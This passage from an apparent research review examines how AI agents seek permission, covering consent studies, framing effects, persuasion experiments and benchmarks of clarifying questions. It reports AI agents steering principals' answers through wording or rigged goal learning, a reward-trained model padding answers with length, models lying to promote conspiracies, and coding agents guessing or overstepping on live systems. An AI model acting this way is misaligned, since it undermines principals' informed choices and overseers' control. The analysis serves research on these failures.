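Under this rule, a doctor needs some idea of what the patient cares about to ask for consent properly, and so does an AI that asks its principal to approve a plan. But the case also shows that knowing what someone would choose isn't enough. Montgomery's doctor kept quiet because she expected Montgomery to choose a caesarean, and the court concluded that Montgomery probably would have.

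Even when doctors do explain, many patients don't understand. Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people in clinical trials. About 76% of participants knew they could withdraw at any time, 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment). These figures had not improved in 30 years.

We also can't rely on patients to notice that they haven't understood. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) cites a study from Argentina in which 51% of patients rated their knowledge of a trial as high, but only 14% did well when tested. Doctors are no better at noticing. *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice* (Bär, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at a Leipzig clinic in which patients who had just seen an anaesthetist were asked to name the type of anaesthetic, one risk and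 any alternatives they had discussed. Of 366 patients, 197 got at least one answer wrong. The anaesthetists thought 94.4% of those 197 had understood, compared with 95.3% of the patients who really had, so their impressions were almost no help in telling the two groups apart.

Some of these figures probably understate how well patients understand what they are told. Nearly all the questionnaires in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested what people remembered, in one study up to five years after they had agreed to take part. A principal who answers an AI's question on the spot doesn't need to remember the explanation for long. *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey in which 275 Romanian adults were given a description of a minor diagnostic procedure and answered an average of 6.8 out of 8 questions correctly. Most of them were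 well educated, and they weren't facing the procedure themselves. Even so, their scores were only moderately related to how well they thought they had understood.

Better explanations help patients understand some things. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a systematic review, includes a project in which patients scored 81% for understanding with a form written for their knee operation and 57% with a general one. In a trial with prostate patients, though, a procedure-specific form made no difference to how well they understood their chances of improvement.

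Unlike a form, an AI could explain a plan in several ways and then ask its principal to describe it back, much as Herd's good employee describes a request back to the boss. It could also spend more time on this than a busy anaesthetist can. So if the only obstacle is that the principal doesn't understand the plan, the AI has a good chance of removing it.

### Advice from vampires

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that somebody can know every available fact and still lack something they need for a decision. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) illustrates the problem with Dracula offering you one chance to become a vampire. Every vampire you meet recommends it, including a friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting. The friend says you can't understand the appeal until you become one. You can't tell whether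 the vampires know something you don't or the bite has twisted their desires.

An experience is *transformative* in Paul's sense if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), an overview with the same title as Paul's book, explains why this is a problem for decision theory. To find the option that is best on average, you need a value for each possible outcome, and part of that value is what the outcome would be like to live through. Paul thinks that people have to imagine an outcome to assess this part, and that they can't imagine a kind of experience they have never had. The calculation is therefore missing a value. The robot beside the wall was also missing one, because it didn't know how much a cat mattered, but it could ask its principal,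 whereas here the principal doesn't know either.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who has helped bring up a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Kind holds that imagining parenthood is like imagining an evening of babysitting, only harder, and that some people are good enough at imagining to do it.

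*Expecting the Unexpected* (Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, 2015) argues that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In its example, as the Encyclopedia describes it, everybody who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. It is still reasonable to look. Paul objects that somebody who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing authentically, by values they have assigned themselves. Authenticity may matter a great deal to a person deciding whether to have a child, but it matters less to an AI's principal who mainly wants to avoid a terrible mistake. An AI could also collect a lot of verdicts.

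But other people's verdicts may not apply. The Encyclopedia gives an example from Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't assume she has a 50% chance of doing the same. She could also be unusual in some way nobody has thought to record, and then neither figure would fit her.

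Psychologists have often found that people misjudge how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people's forecasts were no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This counts against the view that transformative choices are a special case. But it gives an AI little reason to rely on its principal's forecasts, since a forecast about an ordinary week may not be very good either.

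Some changes also raise the question of whose feelings count. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. An AI that served this man would one day get orders from the rich older self he had disowned. Pettigrew proposes combining the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves, and filling the gaps with information about how such changes affect other people. Paul objects that this treats your future self as somebody else. The question would be acute for brain emulation, because an imperfect emulation might change a person's moral character and personality. Studies cited by the Encyclopedia suggest that people regard these traits as most central to who they are.

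### When there is no view to report

Both of these difficulties concern a principal who already has preferences that better information would bring out. But people sometimes form a preference only when somebody asks for it, and psychologists call such preferences *constructed*. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one. Someone with a fixed ranking would have put the same bet first both times. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the chances when choosing and to the money when pricing, so they build a different preference for each task. Changes in wording can have similar effects.

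Preferences that people construct when asked aren't necessarily arbitrary. In a study by Zilberstein and colleagues, people compared the results of heart-transplant policies. They had probably never ranked such results, but their early answers predicted most of their later ones. They could draw on things they already cared about, such as years of life.

Armstrong calls a situation *morally underdefined* if it is so unlike past ones that people have no settled view of what would be good in it. His favourite example comes from the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to forbid states to secede, but it wasn't clear whether the president could stop them. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to stop it. Both positions were possible extensions of the precedents.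 Nobody could have discovered which man was following the country's settled view, because the country had never had to form one.

Brain emulation would raise many questions of this kind. Armstrong asks what people would give up for an end to death, and how much suffering they would still allow. He also wonders about democracy among emulations, which might be able to reproduce. Suppose a rule limited a new emulation to at most half of its "parents'" values. Most people have firm opinions about death and voting, but they probably have none about that rule.

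Armstrong calls most of his examples rather mild, but warns that underdefined situations can be much worse. The clearest cases combine a huge possible benefit with a huge possible loss, so a wrong decision could be a disaster.

### What true information leaves out

Shah's well-meaning assistant would describe the options, give true and useful information about their consequences, and then ask. This addresses a lack of understanding and may help people predict their own feelings more accurately, but asking can't reveal a view that nobody has formed.

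The principal also has to trust the information the assistant provides. In Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving agreed with Shah that an assistant needs to model fewer human values than an AI that tries to represent them all. But he said the main obstacle is whether people can trust what the assistant tells them. He recalled that researchers at OpenAI had trained an early model on human ratings. The raters liked long answers, so the model used every word the limit allowed and then chose longer words. Raters came to believe the model was intelligent, but much of its apparent skill disappeared when the researchers corrected for length.

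Shah's second line of defence was that an AI's ignorance of some human value would rarely matter. Wei Dai, the commenter who had raised the problem of blackmail, pressed him with more examples:

- A friend sends you a new moral argument that bears on a decision you are about to make. Your AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has compromised your friend and is using them to get at you.
- You ask your AI to make you more faithful to a religion or a cause, which could fix your present values in place.
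- You come to suspect that you live in a simulation and that its makers will punish you unless you do what they want.
- Many AIs merge into one, whose goal is a weighted average of their separate goals. To join, you need a formula that covers everything you value. If you can't produce one, you may fall behind those who can.

Shah answered that your AI should tell you its worries about the friend, make sure you understand the consequences, and then go with your decision. He didn't think it would be terrible if a few people fixed bad values in place, as long as most didn't. He said nobody could write the formula for the merger, so he hoped AIs would cooperate in other ways. For example, people could receive points to spend on the choices they cared about. Dai expected the less cautious to merge first and perhaps force everyone else to follow, and Shah agreed that this was plausible.

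Shah also clarified that he had meant failures that happen because an AI doesn't know what someone wants, such as an AI that injects you with heroin because it predicts you will then want more. A threat is different, he argued, because you know you don't want the threatened outcome and are only unsure how to respond. Dai doubted that the two kinds of failure were so separate, because people who don't know their own values are easier to threaten.

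The heroin example favours asking, because you can refuse the injection today, whatever you would say tomorrow. The friend's message is a harder case. Dai argued that if AIs can't tell sound philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, people must either risk manipulation by reading such messages or lose touch with everyone else's thinking by discarding them. Shah suggested that the AI could warn you when a message looked one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai replied that a bad counterargument can be persuasive too. Shah thought that a failure to make AI do what people intend was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem, though he called his numbers "very fake". Dai put the ratio between one and five.

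How rare such cases are depends on what the AI can do. A household robot will rarely put anyone in an unprecedented situation, but an AI that can copy brains may do so often. Shah's claim is therefore most plausible for weak AIs, while the collapse argument is mainly about more capable ones.

### Would knowing people better help?

An AI that knew a lot about human values could overcome some of these difficulties. It would know better which risks its principal would want to hear about. If it knew how thousands of similar people had felt about emigrating, it might also predict someone's feelings about it more accurately than they could themselves. It would still have to treat the prediction with care, because an AI that takes future approval as permission could justify giving someone heroin if they would approve afterward.

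If people have no settled view on a question, the AI has no view to learn yet. A complete record of what Americans valued in 1860 would not have shown whether they thought a president could use force against secession. An AI that tried to predict what people would conclude after enough thought might have to choose between several conclusions, because the conclusion people reached might depend on which arguments they heard first.

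This is a problem for the collapse argument as well as for the reply, because an AI that knew all the values people now have still wouldn't know what to do about imperfect emulations. Armstrong accepts this. He thinks an AI also has to extend human values to new situations, and that fully understanding how to do this is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. Asking has one advantage here, because it lets the principal form the missing view instead of leaving the AI to form it for them.

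It would also help if the AI knew that people hadn't made up their minds. Byrnes suggested training an AI to reject any action that seems to push the world into a situation people have never faced, unless its supervisor approves. If it found a way to solve global warming that would do this, it would consult the supervisor before acting. Another commenter doubted that such criteria would be safe if the AI used them to search for plans, because it would tend to find plans that met every written criterion but violated an unwritten one. Even if the AI does ask, the supervisor may not have an answer.

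### What to do without an answer

Waiting works well if little happens in the meantime, as when a family wants a few days to think about the freezer. But roughly 60 million people die every year, so spending a decade debating emulation would not be a neutral choice. Lincoln couldn't avoid a decision by waiting either, because the states would have left. Waiting may help people understand a plan or form a view of it, but they still won't know what an unfamiliar life is like.

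Even if one AI waits, others may not. Dai later argued in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some risks from AI probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in its development, perhaps of several decades. One reason is that a defence against AI persuasion may require *metaphilosophy*, an understanding of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Such a pause would need agreement between many people, which no single careful assistant can arrange.

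People learn what something is like by trying it. Paul points out that if a new experience is easy to undo, you can have it and move on if you don't like it. She adds that some experiences have lasting effects even when you can reverse the action that led to them. Someone who emigrates and then comes home has still lived abroad. This problem is worse with emulation, because the procedure may alter the mind that has to judge it. A volunteer could partly guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as a bad result, and by asking friends who had not been emulated to judge the outcome.

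Trials can also mislead if they come in small steps. The Encyclopedia uses the example of falling in love. Having coffee with someone new doesn't transform you, and neither does dinner after that, but decades later the relationship may have changed you completely. An AI that asked permission for one small, reversible change at a time might hear "yes" every time without anyone having considered where the changes were leading. It would also need to ask about their combined effect.

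Group deliberation suits unsettled questions because it can produce a settled view. The UK Supreme Court did something like this in Montgomery's case. A 1985 House of Lords decision had led courts to leave the disclosure of risks largely to medical opinion. In 2015, more than 15 years after the birth, the justices unanimously agreed on a new rule because they thought that approach no longer reflected how patients and doctors dealt with each other. Groups can also fail to agree, as Americans did in 1861, and what they agree on depends on who takes part. Irving thought people from all cultures should eventually help rate AI systems. That would make the result fairer, but it wouldn't protect a group from the persuasive bad arguments that worried Dai.

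These responses can work together. The Encyclopedia describes McKinnon's argument that if somebody's present situation is bad enough, they can rationally choose a change without knowing what it will be like. People who were about to die might reasonably volunteer for emulation for that reason, while everyone else waited and discussed the results. The volunteers' families could report whether they still seemed like the same people. If the volunteers said they were delighted, that wouldn't show that the change was good, because people in the vampire example were also delighted after they became vampires.

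## Can the wording of a question decide the answer?

An agent that asks its principal a question has to choose the wording, and the wording can change the answer. A *framing effect* is a change in someone's answer caused by the wording or order of the questions when the facts stay the same.

The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people in the US and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read the same outcomes described as deaths.

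| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will | 22% |

Both rows describe the same programs, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by saying that people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss, and that the wording determines whether they see the outcomes as gains or losses. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have picked the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other.

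The effect has been replicated, though it was smaller than in the original study. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found a standardized effect size of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original, and the effect was statistically significant in 31 of the samples.

The psychologist David Mandel suspected that readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the two wordings would describe different programs. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the wordings shrank from 32 percentage points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each group, and the change could have been chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his test with about 98 people per group and found that the wording still had a strong effect even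 with "exactly" added.

The framing effect doesn't appear every time. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) put a version about loosening Covid-19 restrictions to 1,000 Americans in 2020. Answers to the two wordings differed by only about five points, which could be chance. Most other researchers who tried the experiment during the pandemic found the usual effect.

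Klein and colleagues also repeated an older experiment that is closer to what an agent does when it seeks permission. In 1941, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the US should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. The effect of the wording was about three times as large in the new samples. If personal permissions work the same way, a robot that asks "Do you forbid me to do this?" will receive permission more often than one that asks "May I?"

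### When the agent can predict the answer

An agent that knows nothing about framing will still produce framing effects. It might describe the same choice in terms of lives saved one day and deaths the next, and get inconsistent answers. This is a nuisance, but the agent isn't pushing its principal towards a particular answer.

Suppose the agent can predict how its principal will respond to each wording. If no wording is neutral, the agent chooses the answer whenever it chooses the words. If it also prefers one of the answers, it can get that answer without lying. For example, an AI that would find the sure program easier to run could get its principal to choose it by saying that 200 people will be saved.

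In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent has this kind of power over what it learns. Their agent has to learn its goal while pursuing it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so the child can earn 10 points if its goal is to be a banker but only 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. The child wants as many points as it can get under whichever goal it ends up with. How much it can cheat depends on what it expects its parents to say.

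| What the child expects | What its choice of parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the goal | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Decides the goal if they disagree, but the child can't aim for banking | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing, because either parent reveals the same goal | Uninfluenceable |

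A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the goal it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers. In the middle row, the average is the same whichever parent the child asks:

expected goal = ½ banker + ½ doctor

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control fix the right goal, so that asking can only reveal it. The middle row fails this stricter condition because the mother might say "banker" when the father would have said "doctor". The right goal then depends on which parent the child chooses to ask.

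Armstrong and colleagues show how badly an agent can behave when its learning doesn't meet this standard. In the top row, the child asks its mother even if asking her deducts a point under either goal, because 9 points as a banker is still more than 1 as a doctor. Unriggable learning rules out this waste, but it still allows the agent to reverse a goal. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent should then try to win. If it can swap the two goals before the toss, each goal still has a 50% chance, so the average doesn't change. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

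Two wordings of a question can take the place of the two parents. An agent that can't predict framing effects is in the middle row, where its choice of words may decide the answer but it can't use them to get a particular answer. As it gets better at predicting people, it moves up to the top row. The skill that helps an agent understand its principal therefore also lets it steer them.

An agent could avoid this by treating answers only as evidence of what its principal already wants. If it knows someone will say yes to one wording regardless of what they want, it learns nothing from their yes and has no reason to prefer that wording. But an agent that treats answers as evidence may also overrule them, like the assistant that booked the expensive hotel after hearing "no". If designers prevent this by making a yes or no final, the agent gains by getting the answer it prefers. It is hard to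 design an agent that always obeys the answer and never has a reason to influence it.

### Asking people how they want to be asked

In such cases, Shah's well-meaning assistant would ask its principal how they want to be asked. If that failed, it would choose at random or average.

Going up a level works when people can see that one way of asking is better. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices side by side: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another group saw the two packages with the amounts already added up, all 86 people chose the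 better one. Anyone who had seen both versions would surely ask the agent to add up the amounts.

The disease problem is harder, because neither wording is clearly better. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people don't want their preferences to depend on the wording, but often can't tell which preference to give up when they notice a conflict. Someone might reasonably ask to hear both the number saved and the number who will die. Gaines tried this on a third group, and the sure program was more popular with that group than with either of the other two, so giving both numbers also affects the answer.

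The agent also has to word the question about how to ask. If it can predict the answer to that question too, it can again influence the answer through its choice of wording. The procedure depends on people having steadier views about how they want to be asked than about the choice itself. That is plausible, since someone with no idea what to think about brain emulation may be quite sure they don't want a sales pitch, but Shah gave no evidence for it.

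Armstrong had two objections. The first was that an agent should ask people how to put a question to them only when the question matters, because nobody wants to discuss how a robot should ask about moving six centimetres. The second concerned a possible rule that the agent should do this whenever it could get any answer it liked. A very capable agent might be able to do that with every question from the start, so the rule would not narrow them down. Picking out the important questions takes some knowledge of what people care about, as does deciding whether to ask at all.

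His other objection was that it is much easier to find the wording that brings out someone's real view if you already know the view. This is true, but the agent may not need to know it beforehand. An optician finds the right lenses without knowing the prescription, by following a fixed routine and repeating some comparisons to see whether the patient gives the same answer. An agent could likewise test whether an answer survives a change of wording. It would need to know the psychology of how wording affects people in general, but not a list of their values. The method may fail when people form a preference only as they answer, just as the optician's routine would fail if the patient's eyes changed with every lens.

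### Random choices and averages

If the agent can't find a fair way to ask, choosing at random at least stops it from steering the outcome, provided that somebody else lists the options. An agent that writes the list can still make its preferred plan more likely to be chosen by including three versions of it.

Averaging has a less obvious flaw, which Armstrong and colleagues found by experiment. They put a simulated agent on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step deducted 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent, its goal was an equal mix of the two careers. In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew it. It learned to avoid them and go straight for the money, because half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, is 4.9, far more than it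 could score as a doctor. It scored −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it, when it could have scored 0.9.

Shah meant averaging only as a last resort, when attempts to get an answer have failed. But if the average suits an agent better than the likely answer, the agent has a reason to make those attempts fail. Shah would say that a well-motivated assistant wouldn't do this, but then the protection comes from the assistant's good motive rather than from averaging.

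### Honest argument and persuasion

An agent can steer the answer more when it explains the options than when it asks a one-line question. In an exchange with Shah, Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to distinguish philosophy designed to persuade from honest philosophy that happens to be very persuasive.

Shah suggested that the AI could offer counterarguments to a suspicious letter. It could also tell you that a different letter would have convinced you of the opposite, and ask whether you still wanted to read this one. If the letter fooled the AI too, you would be in trouble, but he saw no particular reason to expect that.

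Dai expected that an AI could *always* find a persuasive letter for the other side, sound or not, so it would put its warning on every letter and the warning would be uninformative. He also thought your friends might stop sending you arguments for fear that your AI would persuade you of the opposite view.

Dai's point about the warning is strong if the AI looks only at what would persuade you. An AI that could check the arguments themselves would do better, and there is some evidence that AI can do this for factual claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models talk to 3,996 Americans, each about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models were allowed to lie, and they could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. When the researchers told them to give only accurate information,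 they became far less able to promote conspiracies.

People seem much worse at this check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up.

But a rule requiring accuracy doesn't prevent framing, since "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" can both be true of the same outcome. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A choice of frame is neither, because it offers no reason and contains no falsehood. Dai's philosophical arguments are also hard to check, since people disagree about what would make them correct.

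### How far AI moves opinions

Language models can change people's minds when researchers tell them to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people talked about political issues with 19 models. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

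Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled humans, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and messages of about 50 words. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A question of one or two sentences therefore gives an agent much less power to persuade than a long briefing would, though a few words are enough to frame a question.

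Other experiments suggest that gentle steering has little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that the large effects in studies carry over to the real world.

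This is reassuring about elections but less so about an agent's questions. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas an agent that asks permission raises the subject itself and gets an answer immediately. Its principal may also have no earlier opinion on the matter, and may be slow to disagree with an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but people who believed they were talking to an AI argued less than those who believed they were talking to a person, and changed their minds more. They thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. A principal has more reason to argue, because their answer decides what the agent does, but they may not realise this.

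A model might also learn to steer users' answers without being told to. If its training rewards it for users' approval, it has an incentive to influence what they say. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It gets its reward when the user enters the right one, so it has a reason to tell them the password.

Approval also seems to be a poor guide to honesty. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. A model trained on ratings like these could learn to mislead, although this is an inference from the ratings, not a training result.

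### Protecting the question

The simplest safeguard is to ask the same thing in several ways. If the answers agree, the wording probably isn't deciding them. If they disagree, the agent knows it has no clear answer to act on and can tell its principal so. If it has many principals, it can give each wording to a different group of them, as Tversky and Kahneman did. A single principal has to answer more than once, which adds to the query burden, and may repeat their first answer just to be consistent. Someone other than the agent should choose the wordings, because an agent could pick several that favor the same answer.

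A neutral drafter could write the question instead of the agent. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar way to make learning uninfluenceable. If you tell an agent to pursue the goal in an envelope, it can't affect a goal that was sealed inside an hour ago, but it can write the goal itself if the envelope will be filled an hour from now. You can prevent this by telling it to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope if you had never switched it on. Similarly, designers could fix a standard form for permission questions before the agent has any plan to defend. The form would cover what the agent will do, what this will change, and whether it may go ahead.

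The form would favour some answers, as the words "allow" and "forbid" do, but the agent couldn't change the slant to suit itself. The agent would still fill in the blanks, though, and could describe switching off a freezer as opening circuit breaker four. A separate AI could write the description, but it would need to know which changes people would want to hear about, and it might share the agent's bias if it came from the same developer. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get a lot right beforehand, including the definition of what counts as asking.

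Another option is to have one AI argue for the plan and another argue against it. This would help against one-sided information, especially if both had the same length limit, since the number of claims matters so much. But Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth when models could lie, so the better case may not win. They also found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a misleading conversation, so a second adviser speaking afterwards could be useful. On a philosophical question, Dai's worry applies to both advisers.

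Warnings also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection against a model trying to change their views. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a more specific remedy on 60 UK policy issues and found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it intended to persuade them. In one version, they could read its exact instructions. But if training gave an agent a habit of steering people, its instructions wouldn't reveal the habit, and its developers may not know about it.

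A principal can also wait and answer again. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to people five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few questions can wait that long, and a later change of mind makes no difference if the agent has already acted on the first answer and can't undo what it did.

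## Do current AI systems ask when they should?

All of these safeguards assume that the agent asks in the first place. To find out whether current systems do, researchers take a task an AI agent could complete, remove a detail, and watch what the agent does. Suppose a user tells an agent to restart the server, and there are two servers. The agent can go wrong in three ways:

- *It doesn't notice the gap.* It finds one server and restarts it, without learning that there is another.
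- *It notices the gap but guesses.* It sees both servers and restarts the likelier one.
- *It asks a useless question.* "Could you tell me more about what you need?" doesn't let the user know that there are two servers.

An agent can also ask when the request was already clear, which only adds to the query burden. Completion rates alone don't show which of these errors an agent made, so newer benchmarks score agents' questions separately from task completion.

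### Gaps that agents miss

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) rewrites problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems, to leave out information. It then checks whether an agent detects the gap, asks a targeted question, and makes good use of the answer. The models tested, both proprietary and open, had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. Telling such a model to ask more or less often doesn't help much, because it then either bothers people whose instructions were complete or misses gaps.

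*LHAW* (2026) does something similar for longer jobs, such as office work at a simulated company. Its tasks may leave out what the agent should deliver, a rule it should follow, which data it should use, or some background knowledge. The benchmark also sorts these gaps by their consequences. Some make the agent fail, some lead it to produce something reasonable that the user didn't want, and some turn out to be harmless, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them.

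*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from this collection to measure how often models ask questions when asking is optional. Each of three models worked through 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks, with a tool for asking the user questions.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point at which the first question came |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
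| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

These figures show how often the models asked, not whether they asked when they should have. If half of the gaps were harmless, GPT-5.2's rate could be about right, but it could also have asked only about the harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, which would have been correct only if every gap was harmless.

The timing is also a mixed sign. By the middle of a job, an agent may have built a lot on a wrong guess, but it may also have to look around before it can discover that there are two servers.

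LHAW adds a line telling its agents to use the question tool for any missing details, though the agents still decide whether to ask. Real users may give no such hint. All three models in the table have newer successors, so the rates are poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026. *AM-Bench* (October 2026) compares agents across models and *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. An agent can't ask anything unless its harness gives it a way to reach the user.

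### Gaps that agents fill by guessing

Agents also guess when the gap is hard to overlook. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews the Noisy-ToolBench benchmark, in which agents tended to invent missing details for a tool instead of asking for them. For example, if a booking tool requires a date and the user hasn't given one, the empty field shows that something is missing. In another benchmark from the same review, ten language models all asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on.

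AgentAbstain pairs each case where the agent should stop with a similar one where it should go ahead, so an agent can't do well by always asking or never asking.

*UnderspecBench*, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, comes closest to testing whether agents weigh the stakes. It has 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in software operations. Within each family, the system and the correct safe action stay the same, while the instruction varies in how clearly it states what the user wants, how clearly it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The benchmark records whether the agent did the right thing, acted on the wrong target or did more than it should have. If the agent didn't act, it also records whether the agent asked, refused, put the task off or returned nothing.

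Five setups of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex made the same kinds of mistakes. They acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and they overstepped mostly when using controls that change a running system. Signs that a mistake could do more damage only weakly affected what they did.

That last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on asking, because the agents seem to have treated a risky ambiguity much like a trivial one. An agent that weighs the value of information asks more readily as the possible loss grows, like the robot that asked about the cat once it knew that cats mattered. The tested agents may not have recognised the danger, or may have recognised it and carried on anyway. Knowing more about what people care about would help only in the first case.

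### Questions that don't help

Models can detect an ambiguity and still ask a poor clarifying question about it, as they did in CLAMBER, a benchmark that AgentAbstain cites. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried to get better questions by changing models' instructions. The models then either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

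Good questions can help a lot. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' tests, four of them nearly doubled the share of GPT-3.5's programs that passed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines what makes a question useful in software projects, where an agent questions a simulated user before starting work. The question has to be about something that affects whether the project succeeds, and the user has to be able to answer it. Past a certain number, more questions can take up the user's time without improving the result, because the answers bring in irrelevant or unusable material that offsets whatever the agent learns. A language model has to process useless answers along with everything else, whereas a rational agent could in theory ignore them and lose nothing.

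### A question with a price and an error rate

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) is one of the few papers that combine a theory of when to ask with a count of needed and needless questions. It is about assistants that remember their users' preferences. Suppose an assistant has recorded that you like detailed technical explanations, and six weeks later it reads a sentence saying you want short summaries with no code. You may have moved into management, you may want brevity only in certain meetings, or you may have been sarcastic. An attacker may also have planted the sentence in a document you shared.

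The model of a question is simple. Asking always costs the agent κ, and the answer is wrong with probability ε. A wrong decision costs 1, whether the agent accepts a planted claim or rejects a genuine one. Let p be the probability that the claim is planted. If the agent doesn't ask, it goes with the likelier possibility and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). If it asks and does what the answer implies, its average loss is κ + ε. It should therefore ask when

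min(p, 1 − p) > κ + ε

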